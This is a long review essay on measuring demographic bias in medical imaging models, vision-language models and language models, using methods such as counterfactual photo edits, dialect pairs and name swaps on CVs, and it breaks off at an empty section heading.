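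Race can be recovered from DINOv2's features almost as well as from RAD-DINO's, although nobody trained DINOv2 to diagnose anything. Recovering race from a diagnostic model's features is therefore weak evidence of how the model diagnoses. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) explains why with coloured shapes. A model that sorts shapes by colour may compute two features, and a second model could sort the same shapes into crosses and circles by weighting those features differently, even though the first model does not use shape. In the terms used for proxies, the test shows that a diagnostic model has the capacity to distinguish race, but not that it uses race to diagnose.

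One way to test whether a model uses an attribute is to remove the information about it. In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed from the embeddings whatever a linear model could use to predict an attribute, then retrained the diagnostic models. Removing race lowered the average AUROC for diagnosis by 0.0015, and removing sex lowered it by less than 0.001. Removing the signs of heart failure, which were harder to recover than sex or race, lowered it by 0.018. Race therefore adds little to diagnosis beyond what the rest of the embedding provides. But the original models could still have used race, because retraining can replace the removed information with correlated features. The removal was also incomplete, since a more flexible model could still recover race with an AUROC of 0.91.

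Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, instead vary how strongly a diagnostic model encodes the attribute. They add a second output that predicts the attribute and train 125 versions of the model. Training pushes the features shared by both outputs to reveal the attribute in some versions and to hide it in others. If the versions that reveal more also have more unequal error rates, the researchers conclude that the model is taking a shortcut.

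For enlarged hearts, the test found a shortcut through race, with a correlation of 0.47 between how strongly the model encoded race and how unfair it was. Some versions of the model were fairer than the original and just as accurate. For fluid around the lungs, the test found a weak shortcut through age, with a correlation of 0.22. The correlation rose to 0.67 when the researchers skewed the training data so that patients with fluid were about eleven years older than the others, and it disappeared when they balanced the ages.

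Even among models that revealed age about equally well, performance differed by 47% per decade of age after training on the skewed data and by 1.6% after training on the balanced data. A skin model encoded age strongly and was much worse at finding acne in older patients, but changing the encoding had no significant effect on that gap. Something else probably caused the gap, such as acne looking different at different ages.

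Askari and Golnari's results also suggest that age can matter. They erased the race, sex and age information that a linear model could detect. With BiomedCLIP, the rate at which the model classified sick patients as healthy was 16.7 percentage points higher for those under 40 than for the largest age group before the erasure, and 5.4 points higher after it. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell only from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The gap between Black and White patients also narrowed with BiomedCLIP, but the change was within the margin of error.

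### Corrections that fail at new hospitals

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained 3,456 models on the Boston X-rays. Models whose features revealed more about patients also had larger gaps between groups in missed disease. For fluid around the lungs, the correlation between how strongly a model encoded race and its racial gap was 0.71. The researchers read this as evidence of shortcuts, but the correlation is weaker evidence than Brown and colleagues' experiment, because a training setting that strengthens the encoding could also widen the gap for another reason.

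Several methods closed the gaps on new X-rays from Boston with little loss of AUROC. Some give more weight to groups for which the model performs poorly, and others penalize the network for using features that reveal the group. However, when the task was to declare an X-ray free of findings, models with more equal error rates across groups also had larger differences in calibration between them.

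The improvements often did not carry over to X-rays from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues compared fairness in Boston with fairness on outside data for 16 combinations of task and attribute. In five, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. They also describe a model trained at Stanford that wrongly classified sick men and women as healthy at almost the same rate there. When the model was used on Boston data, that rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men.

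When the researchers chose the models that encoded the least demographic information, instead of those with the smallest gap in Boston, the gaps elsewhere were smaller on average. They do not recommend removing such information from every model. Sex, for example, is a causal factor in breast cancer, and a model should reflect that.

### Equal ranking with unequal errors

A model can have unequal error rates across groups even if it separates sick from healthy patients equally well in every group. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested how common this is. They built 133 diagnostic models on 13 public encoders, using about 702,000 images of chests, skin and retinas. Of these, 117 each detect one of 13 findings in chest X-rays. Each has a single threshold for all patients, set to catch 80% of cases in validation data.

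Among the chest X-ray datasets, only those from Boston and Stanford record race. Within each hospital, Lotfinia and colleagues compared the highest-scoring racial group with the lowest. That gap is always above zero by chance, so they estimated its expected size by repeatedly resampling patients:

| Gap between racial groups, 117 chest models | Boston | Stanford |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a significant AUROC gap | 0 | 0 |
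| Median AUROC gap | 0.060 | 0.034 |
| Median AUROC gap expected by chance | 0.046 | 0.033 |
| Models with a significant false positive rate gap | 107 | 54 |
| Median false positive rate gap, per 100 X-rays without the finding | 12 | 6 |
| Median gap expected by chance, per 100 | 4 | 3 |

An invented example shows how both results can hold. Each group has five patients without a finding and five with it, and every score in group B is 15 points higher than its counterpart in A. The model flags scores of 50 or more, shown in bold:

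| | Without the finding | With the finding | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 10, 20, 30, 40, **50** | 45, **55**, **65**, **75**, **85** | 20% | 80% |
| Group B | 25, 35, 45, **55**, **65** | **60**, **70**, **80**, **90**, **100** | 40% | 100% |

Sensitivity is the true positive rate. Within each group, a patient with the finding scores higher than one without it in 24 of 25 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.96. Adding 15 points to every score in group B leaves the patients' order unchanged but puts more of them over the threshold.

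The real models showed signs of the same pattern. Among Boston patients under 40, they typically flagged 28% of White patients' X-rays that lacked the finding and 13% of Hispanic patients' X-rays that lacked it. They caught 70% of cases among the White patients and 50% among the Hispanic patients. Among all patients at each hospital, however, no racial gap in sensitivity was significant.

Equal AUROCs do not rule out the use of race, because a shortcut that added a fixed amount to one group's scores would leave each group's AUROC unchanged. These AUROCs also measure only how well the model ranks patients within each group. If a hospital put both groups in the example on one waiting list, a healthy patient from B with a score of 65 would come before a sick patient from A with a score of 55.

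Lotfinia and colleagues also did not prove that the AUROCs are equal. In Boston, their test could typically detect only gaps of about 0.08 or more. Kim and colleagues report an average racial gap of 0.069, with a margin of error that excludes zero. But this is the gap between the best and worst of four groups, which would exceed zero even if the model worked equally well for all of them. The averages for the individual groups were close, from 0.752 to 0.767.

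Lotfinia and colleagues repeated the tests on 299 more models and found that the gaps in false positive rates did not depend on the encoder. The gaps were about as large with encoders trained on racially balanced data, and even with a network with random weights. However, ranking differed by age in 64 of the 117 chest models, so thresholds do not fully explain the differences for every attribute.

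### A threshold for each group

If the two groups' scores differ only by a shift, a hospital can equalise the error rates without retraining the model. In the example, raising B's threshold to 65 gives both groups a false positive rate of 20% and a sensitivity of 80%. The model would then miss the patient in B who has the finding and a score of 60. Lowering A's threshold to 35 instead would catch every case in both groups, but 40% of patients without the finding would get a false alarm. The choice depends on how harmful a missed case is compared with an unnecessary examination.

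Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining thresholds before retraining, but they did not test separate thresholds. The main objection to separate thresholds is that they use race openly, so two patients with the same score could get different results because of their recorded race. Race may also be missing from the records. In the data that Gichoya and colleagues used, it was unknown for 15% of Boston patients and 28% of Stanford patients. For small groups, a threshold based on a few hundred patients may be set too high or too low.

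Using a single threshold does not make a system blind to race if its scores already differ by race. Gichoya and colleagues doubt that developers can make "colorblind" imaging models, because race is so hard to isolate in the image. They recommend designing models to equalise outcomes, which requires knowing patients' race at least during testing. This is a good reason to record race for audits, but it does not settle whether a hospital should use race to decide an individual patient's result.

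*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reduced a racial gap in underdiagnosis by setting a separate threshold for each X-ray view, a method that does not need race when the model is in use. But view cannot fully explain racial gaps. When Lotfinia and colleagues compared patients within the same hospital and view, 102 of the 117 models still had a significant racial gap in false positive rates.

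### Age, disease rates and view

Racial groups in these datasets also differ in age and health. Black patients in the Stanford data are five to eight years younger on average than White and Asian patients. In the Boston data, 38% of Black patients' X-rays show no finding, compared with 29% of White patients'. Glocker and colleagues resampled the test data to balance the groups' sizes, ages and disease rates. Before resampling, their model wrongly labeled 25% of Black patients' abnormal X-rays in the Boston data as having no findings, compared with 19% of White patients'. After resampling, the rates were 21% and 20%. But the model still detected only 80% of cases of fluid around the lungs among Black patients, compared with 85% among White patients.

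When Lotfinia and colleagues held hospital, age band and view constant together, 88 of the 117 models still had a significant gap in false positive rates. Comparing AUROC at that level of detail is much less informative, because the groups are so small that a gap would typically have to reach 0.14 to be detectable. Combining the hospitals gives larger groups but can produce misleading gaps, because the hospitals treat different mixes of patients. When the researchers pooled all patients, 40 models appeared to have a racial gap in AUROC, even though none did within either hospital.

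Neither study could fully control for how sick patients were or how accurate their records were. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, a finding that the record does not mention counts as absent. If radiologists left a finding out of one group's reports more often, more of the model's correct detections in that group would count as false positives. Choosing a new threshold to equalise false positive rates would then make the model miss more real disease in that group.

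## Experiments that change one detail of a photograph

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text, so an employer can show it an applicant's photograph and ask for a judgement. An auditor who compares the model's answers about different people may not be able to tell which details it responds to. Suppose it calls 70% of people with glasses competent and 55% of people without them. The people with glasses may also be older, dress more formally and have better cameras, and any of these could explain the gap. Adding more photographs would not help if they differ in the same ways.

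Researchers can avoid this problem by comparing each picture with an altered copy of itself, called a counterfactual edit. Image-editing models can now add glasses to a face from a written instruction and leave most of the picture alone, so researchers can make thousands of these copies.

### Fifty versions of each face

For *StylisticBias*, Kolli, Cavelius and colleagues (2026) generated 500 faces with one image model and used another to make about 50 versions of each, or about 25,000 images in total. The faces cover three age groups, two genders, five ethnicities and three body types. Each edit changes one cue, such as hair colour, glasses, a beard or clothes. They checked 90% of the images by hand and found that 98% of those were as intended. They then dropped edits that were hard to see, redundant or unreliable, which left 34 kinds of edit and 15,726 images to judge.

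Six open models, which anyone can download, answered 25 questions about each image. Each question offered two options, such as "wealthy" and "poor" or "honest" and "fraudulent". The order of the options can affect a model's answer, so the researchers asked each question in four arrangements, three times each. The image's preference score for a question is the share of those 12 answers that were favourable.

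Kolli and colleagues use two summary scores:

- Variation strength compares groups of unedited faces. For each question, it is the standard deviation of the groups' average preference scores. The researchers then average it over the 25 questions.
- Signed bias shift measures the effect of an edit. It is the edited image's preference score minus the original's, averaged over all faces and questions.

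For example, if a model gives favourable answers for 70% of young faces, 60% of middle-aged faces and 50% of elderly ones, the standard deviation across the three groups is 0.08. If adding glasses raises the share of favourable answers from 60% to 64%, the shift is +0.04.

Variation strength averaged 0.075 for age, 0.069 for body type, 0.038 for ethnicity and 0.030 for gender, though body type mattered more than age in three of the six models. Variation strength is a standard deviation, which for two groups is half the gap between them, so the average gap between men and women was 6 percentage points. For age, the average gap between the most and least favoured groups was 16 to 18 points. The models' judgements of elderly and obese people tended to be less favourable.

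These four figures come from comparing different faces, so they can reflect other differences between the groups, a problem that edits are meant to avoid. The researchers removed some of those differences by asking for neutral expressions, white backgrounds and no accessories. But if the image generator tends to draw elderly people with sterner faces, the score for age will include any effect of sternness on the models' outputs.

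### Clothes and camera distance

The signed bias shift does come from edits. Of the 34 kinds, about 15 account for nearly 80% of the total shift when shifts in both directions count. If every kind mattered equally, 15 would account for 44%. Clothes changed the models' judgements most:

| Edit | Young | Middle-aged | Elderly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional clothes | +0.085 | +0.126 | +0.163 |
| Casual clothes | +0.021 | +0.054 | +0.097 |
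| Streetwear | −0.067 | −0.022 | +0.017 |
| Worn or distressed clothes | −0.174 | −0.173 | −0.148 |
| Full beard (men only) | +0.069 | +0.073 | +0.092 |
| Thick-rimmed glasses | +0.033 | +0.054 | +0.065 |
| Messy hair | −0.055 | −0.065 | −0.066 |
| Acne | −0.065 | −0.054 | −0.038 |

The clothing edits also change the framing, from the head and shoulders in the original pictures to the whole body. Kolli and colleagues caution readers about this, but they still conclude that age amplifies the effect of clothes, because every outfit has a larger effect for elderly people than for young ones. However, the difference between professional clothes and streetwear is about 0.15 in all three age groups. This suggests that much of the apparent amplification is common to all the full-body pictures, perhaps because wrinkles are harder to see from further away.

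Comparisons between outfits avoid this problem because the framing stays the same. Changing from worn to professional clothes raises the score by 0.26 for young people and 0.31 for elderly people, which are large effects on a scale from 0 to 1.

The effect also depends on the question. Averaged over all the edits, the shift was +0.24 for "stylish" against "unstylish" and +0.11 for "wealthy" against "poor", but close to zero for honesty, loyalty and trustworthiness. The style and wealth shifts together roughly equal the net shift summed over all 25 questions. Clothes are good evidence of style and some evidence of wealth, so a model that changes those answers is not necessarily wrong.

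The average effect of a detail can be near zero because it raises scores for one group and lowers them for another. Multiple piercings lowered men's scores by 0.023 and raised women's by 0.011. An auditor who looked only at the overall average would conclude that piercings hardly matter.

### Attractiveness

Attractiveness is irrelevant to most decisions, but comparisons between recorded groups usually do not detect its influence. In *Beauty and the Bias*, Gulati, D'Incà and colleagues (2025) tested for this influence with a beauty filter from a popular selfie app. They used photographs of 462 real people with neutral expressions, identical clothes and uniform backgrounds, plus a filtered copy of each. Human raters had scored both versions for attractiveness in an earlier study, and the filter raised the ratings of 96.1% of the faces and lowered none.

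Seven open models then answered 91 two-option questions about the people's likely jobs, traits and circumstances. On average, the filter significantly changed a model's answers to 83.8% of the questions, according to the paper's results (the abstract gives 86.2%). Chance alone would produce about 1% at the significance threshold the researchers used. Among the 33 questions that offered a choice between a positive and a negative trait, the filter changed answers to 92.6%, and in nearly every case the filtered faces received the more positive answers. Psychologists call the same tendency in people the attractiveness halo effect.

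Eight questions asked about pairs of jobs in which appearance helps with one more than the other, such as model and makeup artist. The filter changed the answers to 91.1% of these questions, about the same as for the traits, so its effect was not limited to questions where looks matter.

These percentages are the share of questions on which the filter had a detectable effect, not the size of that effect. With 462 people and 12 answers per picture, even a small shift can be statistically significant.

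A filter that smooths the skin may make people look younger as well as more attractive, although Gulati and colleagues describe attractiveness as the only difference between the two versions of a face. With the filter on, differences by age narrowed significantly in one model and differences by race in three, while differences by gender widened in five. These results are consistent with the filter also changing how old a face looks, or how typical it looks of its race or sex. Editing apparent age on its own would help to separate the effect of looking young from the effect of looking attractive.

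In *When Algorithms Play Favorites*, Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied attractiveness by generating faces rather than editing them. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 to make 13,200 faces from prompts that combined a race and a gender with a word such as "attractive", "unattractive", "intelligent" or "unhappy". Faces generated with positive words tended to resemble the "attractive" ones, especially for Asian and Black women, but the pattern was inconsistent for white people.

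The researchers then ran three gender classifiers on the images. InsightFace correctly classified 94.6% of the "attractive" women and 73.0% of the "unattractive" ones. DeepFace classified only 11.7% of the "unhappy" women as women. FairFace was more than 90% accurate in every category.

Nobody rated these faces, so the label "unattractive" comes only from the prompt. Some of the same researchers found earlier that the "unattractive" women the generator produces look older, smile less and, particularly if they are Asian, wear no makeup. Gender classifiers rely heavily on makeup around the eyes and lips. The classifiers clearly make more errors on some women than on others, but the cause could be age, expression or makeup instead of attractiveness.

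Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, extended the work to 26,400 faces and a newer version of the generator. They found that when the prompt named no trait, the newer version's women resembled its "attractive" faces more than its "unattractive" ones, while the opposite was true of its men. This is a problem for any experiment that begins with synthetic faces, because the starting face already reflects the generator's default for a man or woman. Kolli and colleagues tried to counter this by asking for average-looking people with visible pores, minor blemishes and slightly asymmetrical faces.

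### Real photographs with a new face

In *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with 48 real photographs, eight for each of six occupations, and used an image editor to change only the face. Each photograph has ten versions, one for each combination of five races and two genders, with the same clothes, pose and background. The researchers evaluated five models on the 480 images with a set of tests called REFLECT.

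In one test, researchers gave models two versions of the same photograph and asked which person looked more likely to have a high income, looked better educated, or would be more comfortable to ask for directions. The models tended to choose male faces for income and female faces for directions, and they rarely chose Black women for income. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was especially consistent. On the income question, it chose the same group more than nine times in ten for 79% of the possible pairings of two groups.

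The prompt, however, told the models to approximate how people in society might judge others, even if the judgement was a stereotype. A model can report a stereotype accurately without applying it to anyone, so this test is weak evidence of how the same model would treat an applicant.

Another test is closer to a real decision. The model plays a hiring manager who reads a short biography, sees a portrait and recommends a salary. The researchers removed names and gendered pronouns from the biographies and combined each biography with every portrait for the same occupation, making 24,000 combinations. They report significance tests for three models:

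| Model | Overall effect of race | Overall effect of gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 90B | Significant (p < 0.001) | Not significant (p = 0.13) |
| GPT-5 | Not significant (p = 0.055) | Not significant (p = 0.35) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Not significant (p = 0.47) | Not significant (p = 0.08) |

Opposite effects in different occupations can cancel out in an overall figure. Gemini's recommendations did differ significantly by race for cooks, nurses and teachers, and by gender for cooks and lawyers. For GPT-5, only one of the 18 tests on separate occupations was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance would produce. Chen and colleagues emphasise the size of the gaps and conclude that disparities persist in all three models. The evidence for this conclusion is strong for Llama, mixed for Gemini and weak for GPT-5.

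The researchers also checked for unintended changes. The edited versions differed mainly in the face, but in about 12% of the images the person's expression differed from that in most other versions of the same photograph. Some edits also put a woman's face on a man's body or the reverse. In a third test, models guessed a person's salary bracket from the picture alone. The gap between men and women was larger for these mismatched images, but it remained when the researchers excluded them.

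The choice of image editor mattered more. Chen and colleagues repeated the salary-bracket test on a smaller set of pictures made with a different editor. The gap between men and women went in the same direction with both editors in every occupation for GPT-5, but in only half of the occupations for Gemini and Qwen. Some of that disagreement is probably noise, because there were two photographs per occupation, but a gap that changes direction with the editor is poor evidence about the model.

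Edited photographs remove much of the confounding. The researchers compared Gemini's salary guesses on their edited images with its guesses on VisBias, an earlier collection of ordinary photographs. For every racial and gender group, the guesses differed more from the overall pattern on the ordinary photographs, and for Middle Eastern people the difference was about 12 times as large. The choice of photographs may explain part of this, and the results for education were mixed.

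### When the right answer is "cannot tell"

In most of these experiments, the model has to choose between two answers, neither of which a face can justify. Kolli and colleagues told their models that there was no correct answer, to discourage them from refusing. A forced choice can reveal a slight leaning, but it cannot show whether the model would act on it if it could decline. Chen and colleagues had to discard 19% of their paired comparisons, mostly because a model refused to answer. The share was 35% for the question about asking for directions.

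*FairLens* (Khazaie, Radwan and Raza, 2026) tests, among other things, whether models decline to answer when they should. It put 69 questions about hiring, law and healthcare to eight models, using 1,505 real, unedited photographs of faces. For many of the 38 multiple-choice questions, such as whether somebody looks like a criminal, the correct answer is "Cannot tell". Others state the relevant facts, such as that a candidate has the required qualifications, and the model should rely on those facts. An answer is "sound" if it is correct by these standards.

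| Model | Sound answers | Answered when it should have said "Cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| Ovis2.5 | 93.8% | 5.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.1% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-VL | 65.8% | 31.9% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 35.0% | 82.2% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 21.9% | 99.0% |

The last column covers questions about roles and conditions, such as whether somebody is a doctor or a nurse. A leaning that appears when a model is forced to choose would affect nearly all of Llama's answers to these questions, but few of GPT-5.2's. Llama gave unsupported answers about almost everybody, so its rate of giving them differed the least between groups, by 0.7 percentage points. GPT-5.2's weakest area was hiring, where 67.4% of its answers were sound. Refusals may explain some of this, because the scoring counts an answer that matches none of the options as unsound.

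On FairLens's hiring questions, Qwen2.5-VL gave unfavourable answers for 3.5% of men and 0.8% of women. The gap is under three percentage points, but men received such answers about four times as often. FairLens compares photographs of different people, so it cannot show whether the difference was caused by gender or by something else, such as the men smiling less.

### Edits that make a candidate more likely to be chosen

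A model that declines to guess a person's job from their face may still choose between two job candidates when told to. *Visual Persuasion* (Cherep et al., 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.2, on choices between job candidates, products, houses and hotels, starting with 100 images for each category. The candidates were synthetic people, mostly shown at full length.

An image editor first made one improved version of each picture. The researchers then refined the editing instructions over 10 to 30 rounds, using another model's comments on what would have changed its choice. Finally, the nine models chose between versions of different pictures, such as one candidate's original and another candidate's refined version, seeing each pair in both orders. Every picture has all three versions, so differences between the candidates themselves should largely average out. Human participants made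 similar choices. The table gives the share of comparisons that each version won, averaged over all four tasks, for the researchers' own method of refinement. Chance would give 50%:

| Who chose | Original | First edit | Refined version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 57% | 67% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 53% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30% | 54% | 68% |
| Human participants | 29% | 59% | 66% |

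The models were about as easy to influence as people. When comparing job candidates, human participants chose the original picture 19% of the time and the refined version 72% of the time. Replacing human screeners with a model might therefore not make pictures matter more, although a single widely used model would apply the same preference to every applicant.

For job candidates, the successful edits replaced casual clothes with business suits, plain backgrounds with offices, and full-length pictures with portraits from the waist up. They also added smiles and eye contact. When the researchers combined these themes into a single instruction, one edit worked slightly better than the full refinement process. Because the details were changed together, the experiment cannot show how much the suit or the background contributed.

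The bundle closely resembles the studio portraits in the invented hiring example and, like them, would disadvantage any group whose members are less likely to own a suit or have a professional photograph taken. An applicant could fake all of it with an image editor.

Some edits may have changed the pictures too much. Both raters failed to match 11 of 400 originals with their refined versions, and ten of those 11 were pictures of people. At least one failure probably had another cause, because two people in the originals looked almost identical.

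As a remedy, the researchers also tried using an image editor to make the two pictures more alike in irrelevant respects before the model chose. After three rounds, the refined version still had an advantage, but a smaller one.

The candidates in this experiment had no CVs. In REFLECT, where the model was also given a biography, changing the face had no detectable overall effect on the salaries that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro recommended. Because the two experiments changed different details, they don't show whether a suit still helps when the model also has the candidate's record. Testing that would require attaching edited photographs to complete applications.

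GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are the strongest models in these experiments, and their developers have since released newer ones. The experiments by Kolli and colleagues and by Gulati and colleagues had the most detailed sets of questions, but used only open models with at most 14 billion parameters. Gulati and colleagues had little choice, because the owners of the photographs forbid sending them to models that run on a company's servers. They add that GPT-4 often refused to answer questions about a picture of a single face.

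One comparison suggests that the effects of edits may differ between model generations. Kolli and colleagues tested both Gemma 3 and its successor Gemma 4, in a smaller size. The edits tended to shift both models' answers most on the same questions (a correlation of 0.75), but the shifts were smaller in Gemma 4, by 42% for questions about wealth and appearance and by up to 58% for questions about personality.

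## Experiments with written descriptions

Text can reveal a protected attribute even without the obvious words. A CV without a name still lists clubs and languages, and its wording may be more common in one group than another. Experiments are also easier to control with text than with photographs, because researchers can change one word and leave the rest the same.

### Biographies without names or pronouns

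In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained models to predict people's occupations from 397,340 online biographies. They removed the opening sentence of each biography, which named the occupation, and trained each type of model twice, once on the remaining text and once on the same text without first names, pronouns or titles such as "Mrs".

With names and pronouns left in, the simplest model correctly identified 71% of male surgeons but 54.5% of female surgeons. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the model correctly identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would have made the imbalance worse. Across occupations, the model tended to miss a larger share of the minority gender.

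Deleting names and pronouns narrowed these gaps but did not close them, and it hardly changed the models' accuracy. The correlation between women's share of an occupation and the gap in their favour fell from 0.82–0.86 to 0.71–0.74, depending on the type of model. In data with equal numbers of men and women in every occupation, separate classifiers could still guess gender correctly from the stripped biographies 65.5% to 68.2% of the time.

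One of the models, a neural network, gives each word a weight that the researchers could read. The words that best revealed gender included "women", "husband" and "mother". When names and pronouns were removed, the occupation model put more weight on "women" in every occupation. This looks like what Tschantz calls substitution, although the weights alone do not prove that the word changed any predictions. Some of the remaining gap may reflect real differences in what men and women in the same occupation specialise in.

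### The same meaning in two dialects

De-Arteaga and colleagues trained their models for a single task. Today's language models can judge an applicant without training on an employer's past decisions, so their prejudices can come from the general text they learned from. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) tested for such prejudices by adapting the matched guise, a method in which linguists play recordings in two dialects and ask listeners to judge the speakers. Hofmann and colleagues gave language models written texts instead, in African American English or Standardized American English. One text begins "I be so happy when I wake up", and its counterpart begins "I am so happy when I wake up".

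The researchers put each text t into a prompt v, such as "a person who says t tends to be", and recorded the probability that the model gave to a possible next word x, such as "lazy". The strength of the association is the average over the texts of:

log [P(x | v(African American English text)) / P(x | v(Standardized American English text))]

A positive value means the model links the word more strongly with African American English. Some tests used 2,019 tweets and translations with the same meaning. Others used unrelated tweets, because people who speak different dialects often write about different topics. The two approaches gave similar results, and the published figures combine them.

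The study covered 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. The jobs that the models linked most closely with Standardized American English mostly require a degree, such as professor and economist. Those they linked most closely with African American English included cook, soldier and guard. In hypothetical trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had written, the models chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for African American English and 62.1% for Standardized American English. For defendants described as having committed first-degree murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for Standardized American English.

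A tweet is not evidence of guilt, so it gave the models no good basis for either verdict. The trials show the direction of the models' bias, but not how much dialect would matter in a case with real evidence. The researchers ruled out the simple explanation that the models rate any non-standard text lower, since neither Appalachian English nor texts with random errors accounted for the pattern.

The words that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 most associated with African Americans were all positive when the prompt named the group openly, but all negative when only dialect indicated race. An audit that asked these models about race directly would therefore have missed the negative associations.

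### Dialect in newer models

The effect has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) tested 19 models from nine organisations. All 19 rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone and their writers as less educated and less hireable. The difference in hireability was statistically significant in 14 models. Sixteen models rated the writers as less intelligent.

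A lower score for professional tone may partly reflect how informal the text is. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, in which three models rated the same 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. The gaps were largest for articulation, incoherence and lack of sophistication, which describe the writing itself, and smallest for determination. But nearly all the gaps were significant, including those for intelligence and laziness.

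The gaps generally grew when the models saw both versions of a tweet together. In DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%. Naming the dialects in these comparisons increased the gaps further in two of the models. This differs from Hofmann and colleagues' result, but they named the racial group rather than the dialect, and developers may have trained models more carefully on questions about race.

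Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, applied the method to housing. They put 260 sentences into four varieties of English and measured how strongly ten open models linked each variety with words such as "reliable" or "risky". All ten linked both African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than they did Standard American English. Nigerian Standard English, which has more prestige than Pidgin, had more favourable associations than Standard American English when the prompt concerned a prospective tenant, but less favourable ones as the relationship became closer, as with a roommate. The models' associations therefore depend on a dialect's prestige as well as on who speaks it. One weakness is that a language model wrote the Nigerian sentences, though two native speakers checked them. The study also measured word probabilities,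 so it does not show which tenants a model would accept.

*Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) describes earlier work that gives two explanations for why these associations persist. African American English makes up less than 0.2% of the documents in major training datasets, partly because filters remove it. The reward models that developers use to train language models to give answers people prefer also often assign lower scores to text that is closer to African American English.

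### Names on applications

Experiments with names give very different results. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) used a well-known method from labour economics. They made pairs of candidate profiles that were identical except that one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name, and asked 14 models whether to invite each candidate to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs for real entry-level job postings.

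GPT-3.5, released in 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points. It invited only the White-named candidate in 953 pairs and only the Black-named candidate in 443, and treated both alike in the other 94% of pairs. A field experiment with large US employers had found a gap of 1.6 points in the same direction. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-3.5 also favoured men, while most later models favoured women.

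Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' efforts to reduce bias first overcorrected and then moved closer to neutral. The data fit this explanation but do not test it. Only one model represents 2023, and the largest gap in favour of Black names came from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, while a larger model in the same family showed almost none.

*The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage. The models rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked four applicants at a time. None of the 36 planned comparisons by race or gender was significant after correction for multiple tests. Black job applicants received ratings about 0.05 points higher, but this difference was no longer significant after the correction.

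For hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran collected enough data to rule out an average ranking penalty of more than about 0.05 places. The lending and triage tests were less precise and could have missed a penalty as large as one reported in an earlier study. Being listed first improved ranking by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any effect of race or gender they measured.

### Clubs, hobbies and languages

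An employer can delete names from CVs by rule, but other details are harder to remove. For *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) made 100 anonymous CVs for jobs in Singapore and added languages, school activities, volunteering and hobbies that suggested one of four ethnicities and a gender. One model, Gemini 3 Flash, then predicted the candidates' backgrounds. The table gives its F1 scores, which combine the share of each group that the model identifies with the share of its predictions that are correct. A perfect score is 1.

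| Details on the CV | Ethnicity | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.13 | 0.47 |
| Languages | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.47 |
| Languages and activities | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Languages, activities and volunteering | About 0.97 to 0.99 | 0.86 |
| All four | 0.97 | 0.98 |

Languages alone are enough to reveal ethnicity, while several weaker clues together reveal gender. But the researchers always removed languages last, so this table doesn't show whether the other details would reveal ethnicity without them.

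The researchers then had 18 models choose between CVs and score them. CVs with details suggesting Chinese or Caucasian men did best, and those suggesting Malay or Indian women tended to do worst. The average gap between the most and least successful of the eight groups was 6 to 7 percentage points. Asking the models to explain their decisions did not reliably reduce this gap. Some of it could reflect skills, since belonging to a robotics club may be better evidence of technical ability than baking. But when the CVs differed only in the stated language, all four models tested still chose the version suggesting a Chinese candidate most often, although none of the jobs required a particular language.

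*Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested whether models could infer an applicant's background from a CV that listed English as the only language. The study used 620 CVs written for jobs in Sydney and varied the descriptions of community work and interests to suggest one of five backgrounds. Models identified the intended background 76% of the time overall, and every time when the clues were explicit. With the faintest clues, the best model identified it 69% of the time and the worst 9%.

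The same clues had almost no effect on how the models scored the CVs. The common difference between minority and Anglo candidates was below 0.13 points on a 100-point scale. The descriptions had high capacity as proxies, but the researchers found little evidence that the models used them to score candidates.

### Why the results differ

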